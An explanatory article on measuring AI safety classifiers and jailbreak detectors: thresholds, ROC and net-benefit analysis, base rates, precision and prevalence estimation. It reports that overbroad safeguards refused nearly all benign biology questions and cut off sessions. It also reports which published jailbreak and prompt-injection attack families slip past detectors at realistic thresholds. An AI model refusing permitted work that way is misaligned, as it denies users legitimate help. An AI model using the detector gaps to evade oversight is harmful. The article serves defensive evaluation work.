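Many defenses give each request a score, such as 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and flag the request only if the score reaches a threshold the developer picked. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more benign ones. If a developer reports catching 90% of attacks, that result therefore depends on the threshold as well as the classifier. With another threshold, the same classifier might have caught 80% or 97%.

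Trained refusals usually don't produce a score, so evaluating them gives a single operating point (one pair of sensitivity and false-positive rate). An evaluator can try every threshold on a classifier and see all the available pairs.

### From scores to a curve

Suppose a classifier has scored ten requests, and experts have labeled five of them harmful and five benign. These are invented results, from the highest score to the lowest:

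| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Harmful | Harmful | Benign | Harmful | Harmful | Benign | Benign | Harmful | Benign | Benign |

Start with the threshold above 0.95, where the defense flags nothing, and lower it past one request at a time. Each harmful request it passes raises the sensitivity by 20 percentage points, and each benign request raises the false-positive rate by 20 points. Here are some of the stops on the way down:

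| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | 40% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | 80% | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.30 | 100% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. A perfect classifier's curve would rise straight to 100% sensitivity with no benign requests flagged. The curve of a classifier that scored requests at random would stay close to the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. Youden's J, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, is the height of a point above that diagonal.

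The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The ten requests make 25 harmful-benign pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. A random classifier would get 0.5, and a perfect classifier would get 1.

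*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports operating points for CTO, a small cybersecurity model that can also screen requests. Its fast mode scores a request in about 8 milliseconds without generating text. It can also judge a request by generating a short answer, which is slower. The test set was WildJailbreak's evaluation split, with 2,000 harmful requests written to get past a model's safeguards and 210 benign ones in a similar style. The fast mode's AUROC was 0.966.

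| Mode | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% | 0.822 |
| Fast, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% | 0.793 |
| Generated answer | 96.6% | 14.3% | 0.823 |

The generated answers did better on both measures than the fast mode at threshold 0.2, so a developer who could accept the delay would have little reason to use the fast mode at that threshold. The choice between the generated answers and the fast mode at threshold 0.3 is harder. Their values of J were almost identical, but the generated answers missed less than a third as many harmful requests and flagged twice as many benign ones.

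The false-positive rates are imprecise because they come from only 210 benign requests. The 6.7% rate corresponds to 14 requests and has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 11%. The interval for the 16.2% rate is about 12% to 22%.

### What each error costs

The best threshold for the ten invented requests depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 0.60 is best, because it produces two errors while 0.90 and 0.30 produce three each. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, 0.30 is better than 0.60. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 4, the three false alarms at 0.30 total 3, while the one miss and one false alarm at 0.60 total 5.

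To put this generally, let *p* be the prevalence, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false positive. The average cost per request is then

cost = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) × *M* + (1 − *p*) × (false-positive rate) × *F*

Now lower the threshold slightly. The sensitivity rises by some amount Δs, which saves *p* × Δs × *M*. The false-positive rate rises by Δf, which adds (1 − *p*) × Δf × *F*. The change is worth making as long as the saving is larger, which rearranges to

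Δs/Δf > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F*/*M*)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. A typical curve starts steep and flattens out, so the developer should lower the threshold until the slope falls to the value on the right.

For example, lowering the threshold of CTO's fast mode from 0.3 to 0.2 raised sensitivity by 6.6 points and the false-positive rate by 9.5 points, a slope of about 0.69. If half of all requests were harmful, the lower threshold would be worth using whenever a miss was more than about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a miss would have to be more than about 1,440 times as bad. At that rate, in a million requests, the lower threshold would catch 66 more of the 1,000 harmful ones and flag about 95,000 more benign ones.

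A developer who tunes the threshold for accuracy on a test set implicitly assumes the test set's prevalence of harmful requests. About 90% of the WildJailbreak requests are harmful, but few products receive traffic with such a high share of attacks. On that set, a threshold of 0.2 is 94% accurate and 0.3 is only 89% accurate, so accuracy favors the lower one. Flagging every request would be 90.5% accurate, which is also better than 0.3.

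Maximizing Youden's J avoids this dependence on the test set, and it looks neutral because no costs appear in the formula. But on a smooth curve J is highest where the slope is exactly 1, and that point minimizes cost only if

*M*/*F* = (1 − *p*)/*p*

At a prevalence of one in a hundred, choosing the threshold by J is right if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio has to be 999 at one in a thousand and 999,999 at one in a million. But there is no reason to count a harm as worse just because fewer people attempt it. A ratio of a million might be too low for help with a biological weapon, in which case J would set the threshold too high. For a request to write an insult, 999 is probably far too high, so choosing by J would make the defense flag too many requests.

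The harm from errors depends on what happens after a flag. Sending a flagged request to a weaker model inconveniences a legitimate user less than refusing it, which lowers *F* and justifies a lower threshold. The harm from a miss should include only what the defense would have prevented, so it is small if an attacker can get the same help from a search engine. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes a fallback as a far better experience than a refusal and defines the risk as help that malicious actors couldn't have got from other sources.

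### Net benefit

Nobody knows how much harm a miss does to within a factor of ten. Medical statisticians handle this kind of uncertainty with decision curve analysis. They take a plausible range for how many false alarms a person would accept to catch one more case, then see which option does best across the whole range.

The quantity they calculate is net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives − *w* × false positives) / (all requests)

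The weight *w* is how bad a false alarm is relative to how good a catch is. Someone who would accept 100 false alarms per catch has a *w* of 1/100 and should want to flag any request whose chance of being harmful is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. Doctors often start from this threshold probability, *q*, by asking how likely cancer would have to be before a patient would want a biopsy. The weight is then *w* = *q*/(1 − *q*).

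The next table applies this to CTO's operating points for a hypothetical stream of 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Each entry is the number of harmful requests caught minus the weighted number of false alarms. To keep the entries readable, they are not divided by the total number of requests.

| Option | 10 false alarms per catch | 100 per catch | 1,000 per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
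| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, threshold 0.3 | 229 | 823 | 882 |
| Fast, threshold 0.2 | −648 | 795 | 939 |
| Generated answer | −449 | 824 | 951 |
| Flag everything | −8,900 | 10 | 901 |

Someone who would accept only 10 false alarms per catch does best with the threshold of 0.3, and would be better off with no defense than with either of the other two settings. At 100 per catch, the threshold of 0.3 and the generated answers are nearly tied. At 1,000 per catch, the generated answers are best, and flagging everything is better than the threshold of 0.3. A decision curve plots these values across the whole range of *q*, with flagging nothing and flagging everything included for comparison.

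WildJailbreak's benign requests imitate attacks, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms and improve all three CTO rows. The method is still useful with better data, because people who disagree about how many false alarms a catch is worth can see whether their disagreement changes the choice of threshold. If one threshold is best across the whole range from 100 to 10,000 false alarms per catch, they don't need to agree on a number.

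### Separate thresholds for separate harms

Net benefit gives every true positive the same value. That's reasonable for a test that looks for one disease, but a safety classifier may cover weapons, fraud and rude jokes at once. Suppose one request in a thousand concerns a biological weapon and another one in a thousand asks for an insulting poem. If missing a weapons request is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, the optimal slope is about 0.01, and the developer should keep lowering the threshold until the curve is almost flat. If missing a poem request is only as bad as 100 false alarms, the optimal slope is about 10, and the developer should stop while the curve is still steep. A single threshold for both will let through too many weapons requests, block too many poems, or both.

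Mayoral-Vilches found a similar problem when testing CTO on 116 actions that a coding assistant might take, such as running a command. CTO labeled 81% of the tested properties correctly. However, an assistant should take 37 of the actions only on instructions from a trusted source, and at a threshold of 0.5 CTO identified just 24% of these. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised this to 76%, but half of the flags were then wrong. Mayoral-Vilches concluded that deciding whether an action requires a trusted source needed its own, lower threshold.

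Anthropic also uses different classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it divides cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign groups, each with its own response, so it can block one group while only monitoring another. Evaluators need to use the same divisions, because an average sensitivity across all categories could hide a poor result on the most dangerous one, especially if the test set contains few examples of it.

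### High AUROC, low detection

In practice, developers often set a threshold without estimating how much harm each type of error does. They decide what share of benign requests they are willing to flag, perhaps 1% or 5%, and catch as many attacks as that false-positive limit allows. To find the threshold for a 5% limit, a step called calibration, they run the classifier on a sample of benign prompts and pick the score that only 5% of them exceed.

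In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity as it reads a prompt, and for a simpler baseline that measures how unusual the text is. They ran the detectors on four open chat models against twelve families of published attacks. For each combination they set the threshold twice, once on 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions and once on about 1,000 prompts that real people had sent to a chatbot. They then measured false positives on 500 other prompts from real users.

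Thresholds set on the curated prompts produced far too many false positives on real ones. For a detector called MTK, a false-positive budget of 5% led to an actual rate of between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. MTK scored the curated prompts as less suspicious than real ones, so the threshold was too low for real users. Some error is expected with only 200 calibration prompts, but the researchers calculated that chance alone would seldom push the rate above about 9%, and equally small samples of real prompts gave a lower false-positive rate. On a second collection of real prompts, the curated thresholds exceeded the budget in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

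A threshold that is too low also inflates the detector's sensitivity. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across the twelve families with the curated threshold. With the threshold from real prompts, it caught 57%, while false positives fell from 23.6% to 5.4%. A paper that reported the 96.5% alongside the nominal 5% false positive rate would be misleading, because neither threshold achieved both.

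The averages also hid large gaps. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family of attacks but detected only 0.2% of them. This can happen when every attack in a family scores higher than 92% of benign prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92, since an attack outscores a benign prompt 92% of the time. But any threshold that flags fewer than 8% of benign prompts is higher than every attack's score, so it catches none of them.

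Something close to this happened on Llama-2. The calibrated threshold flagged 27 of the 500 benign prompts and detected 11.4% of the same family of attacks. A threshold that flagged 38 benign prompts detected 100%. The prompts in that family were variations on a single harmful request, which could explain why their scores were so close together. The researchers therefore built 850 attacks of the same type with different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3, so the gap wasn't specific to one request.

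With the false-positive rate capped at 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although one had an average AUROC of 0.962. AUROC is a fair summary of how well a classifier ranks requests, but users experience only one threshold, and AUROC covers every possible false-positive rate, including rates such as 40% and 80% that are too high for a product.

CTO had the same problem with planted instructions (prompt injection). Its fast mode separated 165 attacks from 70 harmless controls with an AUROC of 0.998, but caught only 21 attacks at a threshold of 0.5, which was fixed in advance. A larger model from the same developer had a lower AUROC, 0.969, but caught 145 attacks at the same threshold. Neither flagged any controls. When Mayoral-Vilches lowered CTO's threshold to 0.2 afterwards, it caught 88 attacks, still with no false alarms. Mayoral-Vilches rightly treats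 that result as a diagnosis, not as a validated setting.

Published results may also benefit from other favorable choices, such as the choice of random seed. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of examples selected partly by a random seed. Tehabsim and colleagues ran 50 seeds on each of four chat models. The seed in MTK's public release ranked first by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. They don't speculate about why, but they recommend reporting results across several seeds.

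The study's four chat models are small and old, and a detector that reads their internal activity might work differently on a recent model. Some of the detectors were adaptations of the published versions. The attacks were public and had not been adjusted to beat these detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better. On the other hand, detecting an attack prompt isn't the same as preventing harm. Of 40 answers that an automated judge had called harmful, the researchers found only three containing harm that someone could act on. The study's percentages shouldn't be applied to a commercial classifier, but the arithmetic behind them applies to any score with a threshold.

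### How Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it chose a threshold that flagged almost everything in biology. In the launch announcement, the company said most biology and chemistry requests would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and in August it said it had blocked almost all biology queries at launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

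The launch announcement also reported that, on average, under 5% of sessions triggered any safeguard. The two descriptions are compatible because most sessions have nothing to do with biology. The average didn't show how often a biology teacher would trigger a safeguard, because it included sessions spent on unrelated tasks such as writing code or editing a letter.

Anthropic gave several reasons for starting so broadly. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor develop a biological weapon, and it was no longer confident that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions, as it had with earlier models, was enough. It thought misuse could be catastrophic. It also wanted to release the model quickly to people in other fields, and estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Axios' *Anthropic releases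 Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes an Anthropic representative who called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative". The company expected fallbacks on benign requests to decline over time.

This position is coherent if a miss is that harmful. In the net benefit table, flagging everything beat a fairly accurate classifier once a catch was worth 1,000 false alarms. The position also made classification easier, since recognizing that a request concerns biology is simpler than telling a vaccine researcher from someone who wants a weapon.

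But Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that benign requests had triggered the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped mid-task. One company's founder told Axios that users were looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A full estimate of *F* would include lost customers as well as unanswered benign requests.

On August 7, Anthropic announced the change that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. A developer can get a reduction like that in three ways, with different consequences for safety:

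- **Raising the threshold** moves the defense along its existing ROC curve. Fewer benign requests set it off, and it usually misses more harmful ones.
- **Separating the cases better** gives the classifier a new, higher curve. The false-positive rate can fall while the sensitivity stays the same or even rises.
- **Redefining what the defense blocks** changes which requests count as harmful. Interventions fall because the model now answers requests that the old rules told it to block, and whether this makes anyone less safe depends on whether the old rules were right.

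Anthropic's account points mainly to better separation and a narrower scope. The company said the retrained classifier was better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and the rewritten rules exempt benign uses in detail. The launch rules called for blocking questions about lab results, which had always been harmless by Anthropic's own view of the danger, so narrowing the rules gave up little protection on questions of that kind.

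Outsiders can't check whether the classifier also began to miss more harmful requests. Anthropic said it had verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no sensitivity figure. Suppose the launch version flagged 80% of benign biology requests and 99% of harmful ones, and the new version flags 12% of the benign ones. If it still flags 99% of the harmful ones, the change is a clear improvement. If it flags only 90%, which would also fit Anthropic's description, ten times as many harmful requests get through, and whether the change was worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed request does compared with a wrongly flagged one.

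Retraining can also shift misses from one kind of request to another. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced a third of one group of malicious examples in MTK's comparison bank with examples resembling the attacks it had missed, detection of those attacks on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, another of the chat models, the same change cut detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and did not improve detection of the targeted family. Running the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and reporting each category separately would reveal such shifts.

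The 85% itself has more than one meaning. In August, Anthropic applied it to biology-related fallbacks across its products, a total that includes correct flags on dangerous requests. On September 1, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presented it as something the company had recently shared, but applied it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, compared with launch. These denominators can give quite different results. Take 1,000 fallbacks at launch, of which 100 were correct and would still happen today:

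| What fell by 85% | Benign fallbacks left | Correct fallbacks left | Fall in benign fallbacks | Fall in all fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fallbacks | 50 | 100 | 94% | 85% |
| Benign fallbacks | 135 | 100 | 85% | 76.5% |

Both statements could be true if Anthropic measured different samples, or if correct flags were too rare to matter. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* then reported 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, omitting the words "benign" and "elementary". A professional biologist reading that would have been disappointed, because questions about life-science research and development still went to the Opus models.

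Anthropic also changed its cybersecurity safeguards in September, and part of the reported improvement clearly came from redefining what they should block. With Fable 5.1, it began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly help defenders, but continued to block exploit development and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives and, further down the same page, around 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its coding tool. It acknowledged that the new permission accounts for part of the drop.

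The two versions of the 60% figure differ for the same reason. For example, the old safeguards might intervene 100 times, 30 times on source-code searches that the old policy meant to block and 70 times by mistake. If the new safeguards intervene 40 times, all by mistake, interventions fall by 60%. False positives fall by 43%, from 70 to 40, if the old interventions are judged by the old policy. They fall by 60% only if the old interventions are judged by the new policy, which makes all 100 of them false positives.

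Anthropic published results on both kinds of error, at least for cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful requests, meaning they flagged essentially all of them, and that they blocked far less defensive coding work than Fable 5's classifiers did. They were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's, because Anthropic had kept a wider safety margin for the new model, which was more capable at cyberattacks. Greater capability makes a missed harmful request more dangerous, which favors a lower threshold.

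The harmful requests in that test come from the categories that Anthropic still wants to block. Source-code searches aren't among them, so a reader who thinks they should be blocked would calculate a lower sensitivity. A perfect score also doesn't rule out misses. If the test had contained 300 requests and the classifiers had flagged every one, the true miss rate could still be about 1%.

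## How rare harmful requests change the meaning of a flag

A defense with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate does well on most benchmarks, where nearly all of its flags are correct. In ordinary traffic, most of its flags could be wrong because benign requests vastly outnumber harmful ones.

### From error rates to predictive value

Suppose a product receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A defense with 95% sensitivity flags 950 of the harmful requests. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign ones, so about 9% of the 10,940 flagged requests are harmful. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, the defense would flag 999 benign requests, and about 49% of the flagged requests would be harmful.

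In general, let *p* be the prevalence, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. Harmful requests that the defense flags make up *p·s* of all traffic, and benign requests that it flags make up (1 − *p*)·*f*, so

positive predictive value = *p·s* / [*p·s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*]

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the chance that a harmful request gets flagged into the chance that a flagged request is harmful. It's easier to see what the rule does when it's written in odds:

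odds that a flagged request is harmful = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [*s*/*f*]

In the example, the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 999 before any flag. A flag from the 1% defense multiplies them by 95, which makes them 95 to 999. The flag is strong evidence, but the odds started so low that the request still probably isn't harmful.

Raising the 1% defense's sensitivity to 100%, so that it caught all 1,000 harmful requests, would increase the share of correct flags only from 8.7% to 9.1%. The share of unflagged requests that are benign is no more informative, because it is 99.995% with this defense and would be 99.9% with no defense.

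### Why benchmark scores don't carry over

The next table shows how the two defenses score on a test set that is half harmful and on the million requests. F1, a common summary in computer science, is the harmonic mean of precision (positive predictive value) and sensitivity.

| | 1% false positives, test set | 0.1% false positives, test set | 1% false positives, traffic | 0.1% false positives, traffic |
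|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99.0% | 99.9% | 8.7% | 48.7% |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The two defenses look almost identical on the test set, but in traffic one produces ten times as many false alarms as the other. Accuracy is misleading in traffic too, since a defense that flagged nothing would be 99.90% accurate, making it slightly more accurate than either.

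A benchmark can even rank tools in the wrong order for deployment. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well AI models spot fabricated references in scientific papers. On a test set where just over half the references were fabricated, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an F1 of 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.63. DeepSeek caught 91% of the fabrications but also flagged 70% of the genuine references, while Gemini caught 48% and flagged 5%. The researchers consider 2% a realistic share of fabricated references at a conference. At that prevalence, about 16% of Gemini's flags would be correct and fewer than 3% of DeepSeek's, and F1 would fall to about 0.24 for Gemini and 0.05 for DeepSeek. The benchmark's F1 would therefore be a poor reason to choose DeepSeek, though an organizer who cared only about catching fabrications might still prefer it.

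Kim and colleagues also point out that prevalence doesn't affect how tools rank by precision. The tool with the higher ratio of sensitivity to false-positive rate has the higher precision at every prevalence. So if its requests resemble real ones, a balanced benchmark can show which of two defenses would have more reliable flags, but not how reliable those flags would be.

### An upper limit on precision

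A developer who knows only how often a defense flags requests can still put a limit on its precision. The defense can't correctly flag more harmful requests than there are, so

precision ≤ prevalence / flag rate

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests in a million. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, 10 of those million are. Even if the classifiers catch all 10, only 2% of the flagged requests are harmful.

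A low flag rate also limits sensitivity. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a million requests would include 1,000 harmful ones but produce only 500 flags. The classifiers would miss at least half of the harmful requests, even if every flag were correct.

Reviewing the flagged requests gives a lower bound on prevalence. If experts found that 100 of the 500 flagged requests were harmful, at least one request in 10,000 would be harmful, no matter how many others the classifiers had missed.

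### When low precision is acceptable

At 9% precision, a defense raises about ten and a half false alarms for each harmful request it catches. That can be tolerable if each false alarm does little damage.

If a flag only triggers a second automated check, a false alarm uses a little computing time and the user may never notice. The first stage of Anthropic's system sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate classifier. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, at most one in 5,500 of the requests it sends on is harmful. That is acceptable because the first stage doesn't refuse anything by itself.

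A second check can raise precision a lot. Suppose another classifier with the same error rates checks the 10,940 flagged requests from the example, and its mistakes are independent of the first classifier's. It would flag about 902 harmful requests and 100 benign ones, so 90% of the final flags would be correct, but it would miss another 48 harmful requests. Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same requests, so the gain would usually be smaller.

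Falling back to a weaker model is worse for the user than a hidden check. To give weaker answers to 950 harmful requests, the 1% defense would also give them to about 10,000 benign ones. Whether that's worthwhile depends on how dangerous the 950 harmful requests are.

Banning an account is much harsher, and false alarms add up over the life of an account. Someone who sends 1,000 benign requests to a defense with a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. A developer that banned people after one flag would lose most of its heaviest users. Toxicologists would probably be banned more often than average, since more of their questions look dangerous. Kim and colleagues treat a flagged reference as an accusation against a named author and recommend using it only to prompt a human review, and the same caution makes sense for bans.

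### The base-rate argument in computer security

Security researchers had this problem long before AI chatbots existed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers software that watches a network's logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is.

Axelsson imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one ordinary record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be correct, but if it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Several published detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than one in 100,000, although the best came close to that rate.

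Axelsson concluded that the main limit on such a detector is how well it suppresses false alarms, and that researchers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% means 100 false alarms a day on a network with two break-ins.

Part of the argument concerned the one security officer who had to respond to the alarms. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. An automatic refusal, by contrast, takes effect whether or not anyone trusts it, so low precision mainly hurts users. But people who review flags before a ban are in much the same position as the security officer.

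Axelsson also warned that the results depend on the unit of analysis, which was a block of ten log records in part of the paper. For a chatbot, the unit might be a request or a conversation. Suppose the million requests form 100,000 conversations of ten requests each, and the 1,000 harmful requests all occur in different conversations. One conversation in 100 is then harmful, compared with one request in 1,000. But a benign conversation gives the defense ten chances to raise a false alarm, so the false-positive rate per conversation is 9.6% if errors are independent. Precision is still about 9%. An evaluator who combined the prevalence per conversation with the false-positive rate per request would wrongly calculate a precision of 49%.

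### Reporting precision over a range

Since developers seldom know the prevalence exactly, they can report precision at several plausible values. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, propose this for systems that try to stop fraudsters from impersonating people on calls with AI-generated faces or voices. Their hypothetical example has 100,000 interactions and a defense that stops 90% of attacks:

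| Share of interactions that are attacks | False-positive rate | Attacks stopped | Benign interactions interrupted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The AUROC of a given detector would be the same at every prevalence, so it would give no hint of these differences.

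A developer could report the accuracy of a refusal-based defense the same way. With 95% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate, about 91% of flags are correct if one request in 100 is harmful, 49% if one in 1,000 is, 9% if one in 10,000 is, and 1% if one in 100,000 is. A reader who disagrees with the developer about prevalence can then use the figure that matches their own estimate.

Ho and colleagues add that the false-positive rate should be measured on typical traffic, or adjusted to match it, because deliberately difficult benign cases would make precision look too low. They also suggest calculating precision separately for different kinds of request when prevalence differs between them.

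They also suggest running the checks only at high-stakes moments, where attacks are more common. This raises precision only if the skipped traffic was causing false alarms. Suppose 10,000 of a million requests concern biology, including the only 10 that are harmful. Checking only the biology requests raises the prevalence from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. But if the defense never flagged requests on other topics, it will flag the same requests as before, and its precision won't change.

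### How common harmful requests are

Companies have published some relevant figures, though they don't directly measure the prevalence of harmful requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report how often OpenAI's models gave answers that broke the company's rules. They used AI graders on about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026. The table gives the rates for six of the nine content categories that they could compare with an older kind of test, which used real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave.

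| Type of disallowed answer | Per 100,000 answers in ChatGPT | Per 100,000 answers to difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6,700 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21,000 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 2,900 |
| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 16,900 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0 |

The difficult prompts are a poor guide to how often disallowed content appears in real use. Disallowed violent content was over 1,000 times as common in responses to these prompts as in ChatGPT, but none of the responses helped with non-violent wrongdoing, although such help did occur in ChatGPT.

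These figures count bad answers and leave out harmful requests that the model refused. If GPT-5.4 refused 90% of requests for help with violent wrongdoing, the 15.9 bad answers per 100,000 would imply about 159 such requests. If it refused 99%, they would imply about 1,590. Grading errors could also inflate the figures. A grader that marked one acceptable answer in 10,000 as bad would add about 10 cases per 100,000, more than twice the reported figure for extremism.

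The sample also covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. It includes only users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files, requests from other companies' software, and temporary chats, which someone planning a crime might well prefer. The rates also changed over time. For a typical category, they varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next.

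Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by users in exchange for free access. Williams and colleagues had newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations and used the results to predict rates of bad behavior in ChatGPT. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private traffic. That's close enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but it doesn't help much with the rarest requests. If one conversation in 100,000 seeks help with a weapon, a sample of 100,000 would contain about one such conversation.

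Traffic also differs between products. Cunningham and colleagues set two classifier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic.

The definition of harm can affect prevalence even more than the product does. Among the 1,000 people asking about viral proteins in the earlier example, changing the definition can move the prevalence from zero to 100%. Anyone publishing a prevalence therefore needs to specify the product, period, unit and definition of harm.

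### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

If a developer knows a defense's error rates, it can work backwards from the flag rate to the prevalence. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the standard method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The flag rate *q* combines correct flags and false alarms:

*q* = *p·s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

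Solving for the prevalence gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the million-request example, the defense with a 1% false-positive rate flags 1.094% of traffic. Subtracting that 1% leaves 0.094%, and dividing by 0.94 gives the correct prevalence of 0.1%.

A small error in the false-positive rate can greatly change the estimated prevalence, because the estimate depends on the small difference between two much larger numbers. If the developer believed that the false-positive rate was 0.9%, the formula would give a prevalence of 0.21%, about double the true value. At 1.1%, it would give a negative prevalence. Measuring a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 benign requests, and that margin is still as large as the prevalence in this example. Measuring it to within 0.02 points would take about 950,000.

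The formula divides by Youden's J, so the estimate also becomes unstable when a defense is barely better than chance, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes.

In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with a prevalence anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

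An early COVID-19 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, had the same weakness. About 1.5% of the sample tested positive, and the researchers estimated that between 0.7% and 1.8% of people had been infected. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widened the range to between 0.3% and 2.4%, mostly by allowing for differences in test accuracy between laboratories. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the false-positive rate could plausibly have been between 0.2% and 1.2%. Roughly one in eight positive results would be false at a rate of 0.2%, and four in five at 1.2%.

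Some researchers replace negative prevalence estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does. This is reasonable because a prevalence can't be negative, but a developer who published the zero without an uncertainty interval would seem to have shown that nobody makes harmful requests.

The formula also fails if the error rates were measured on requests unlike those in the traffic. One of the jailbreak detectors described earlier flagged 23.6% of real benign prompts at a threshold meant to flag 5%. If every request in a product were benign, a developer who used the 5% rate in the formula would estimate that 20% were attacks.

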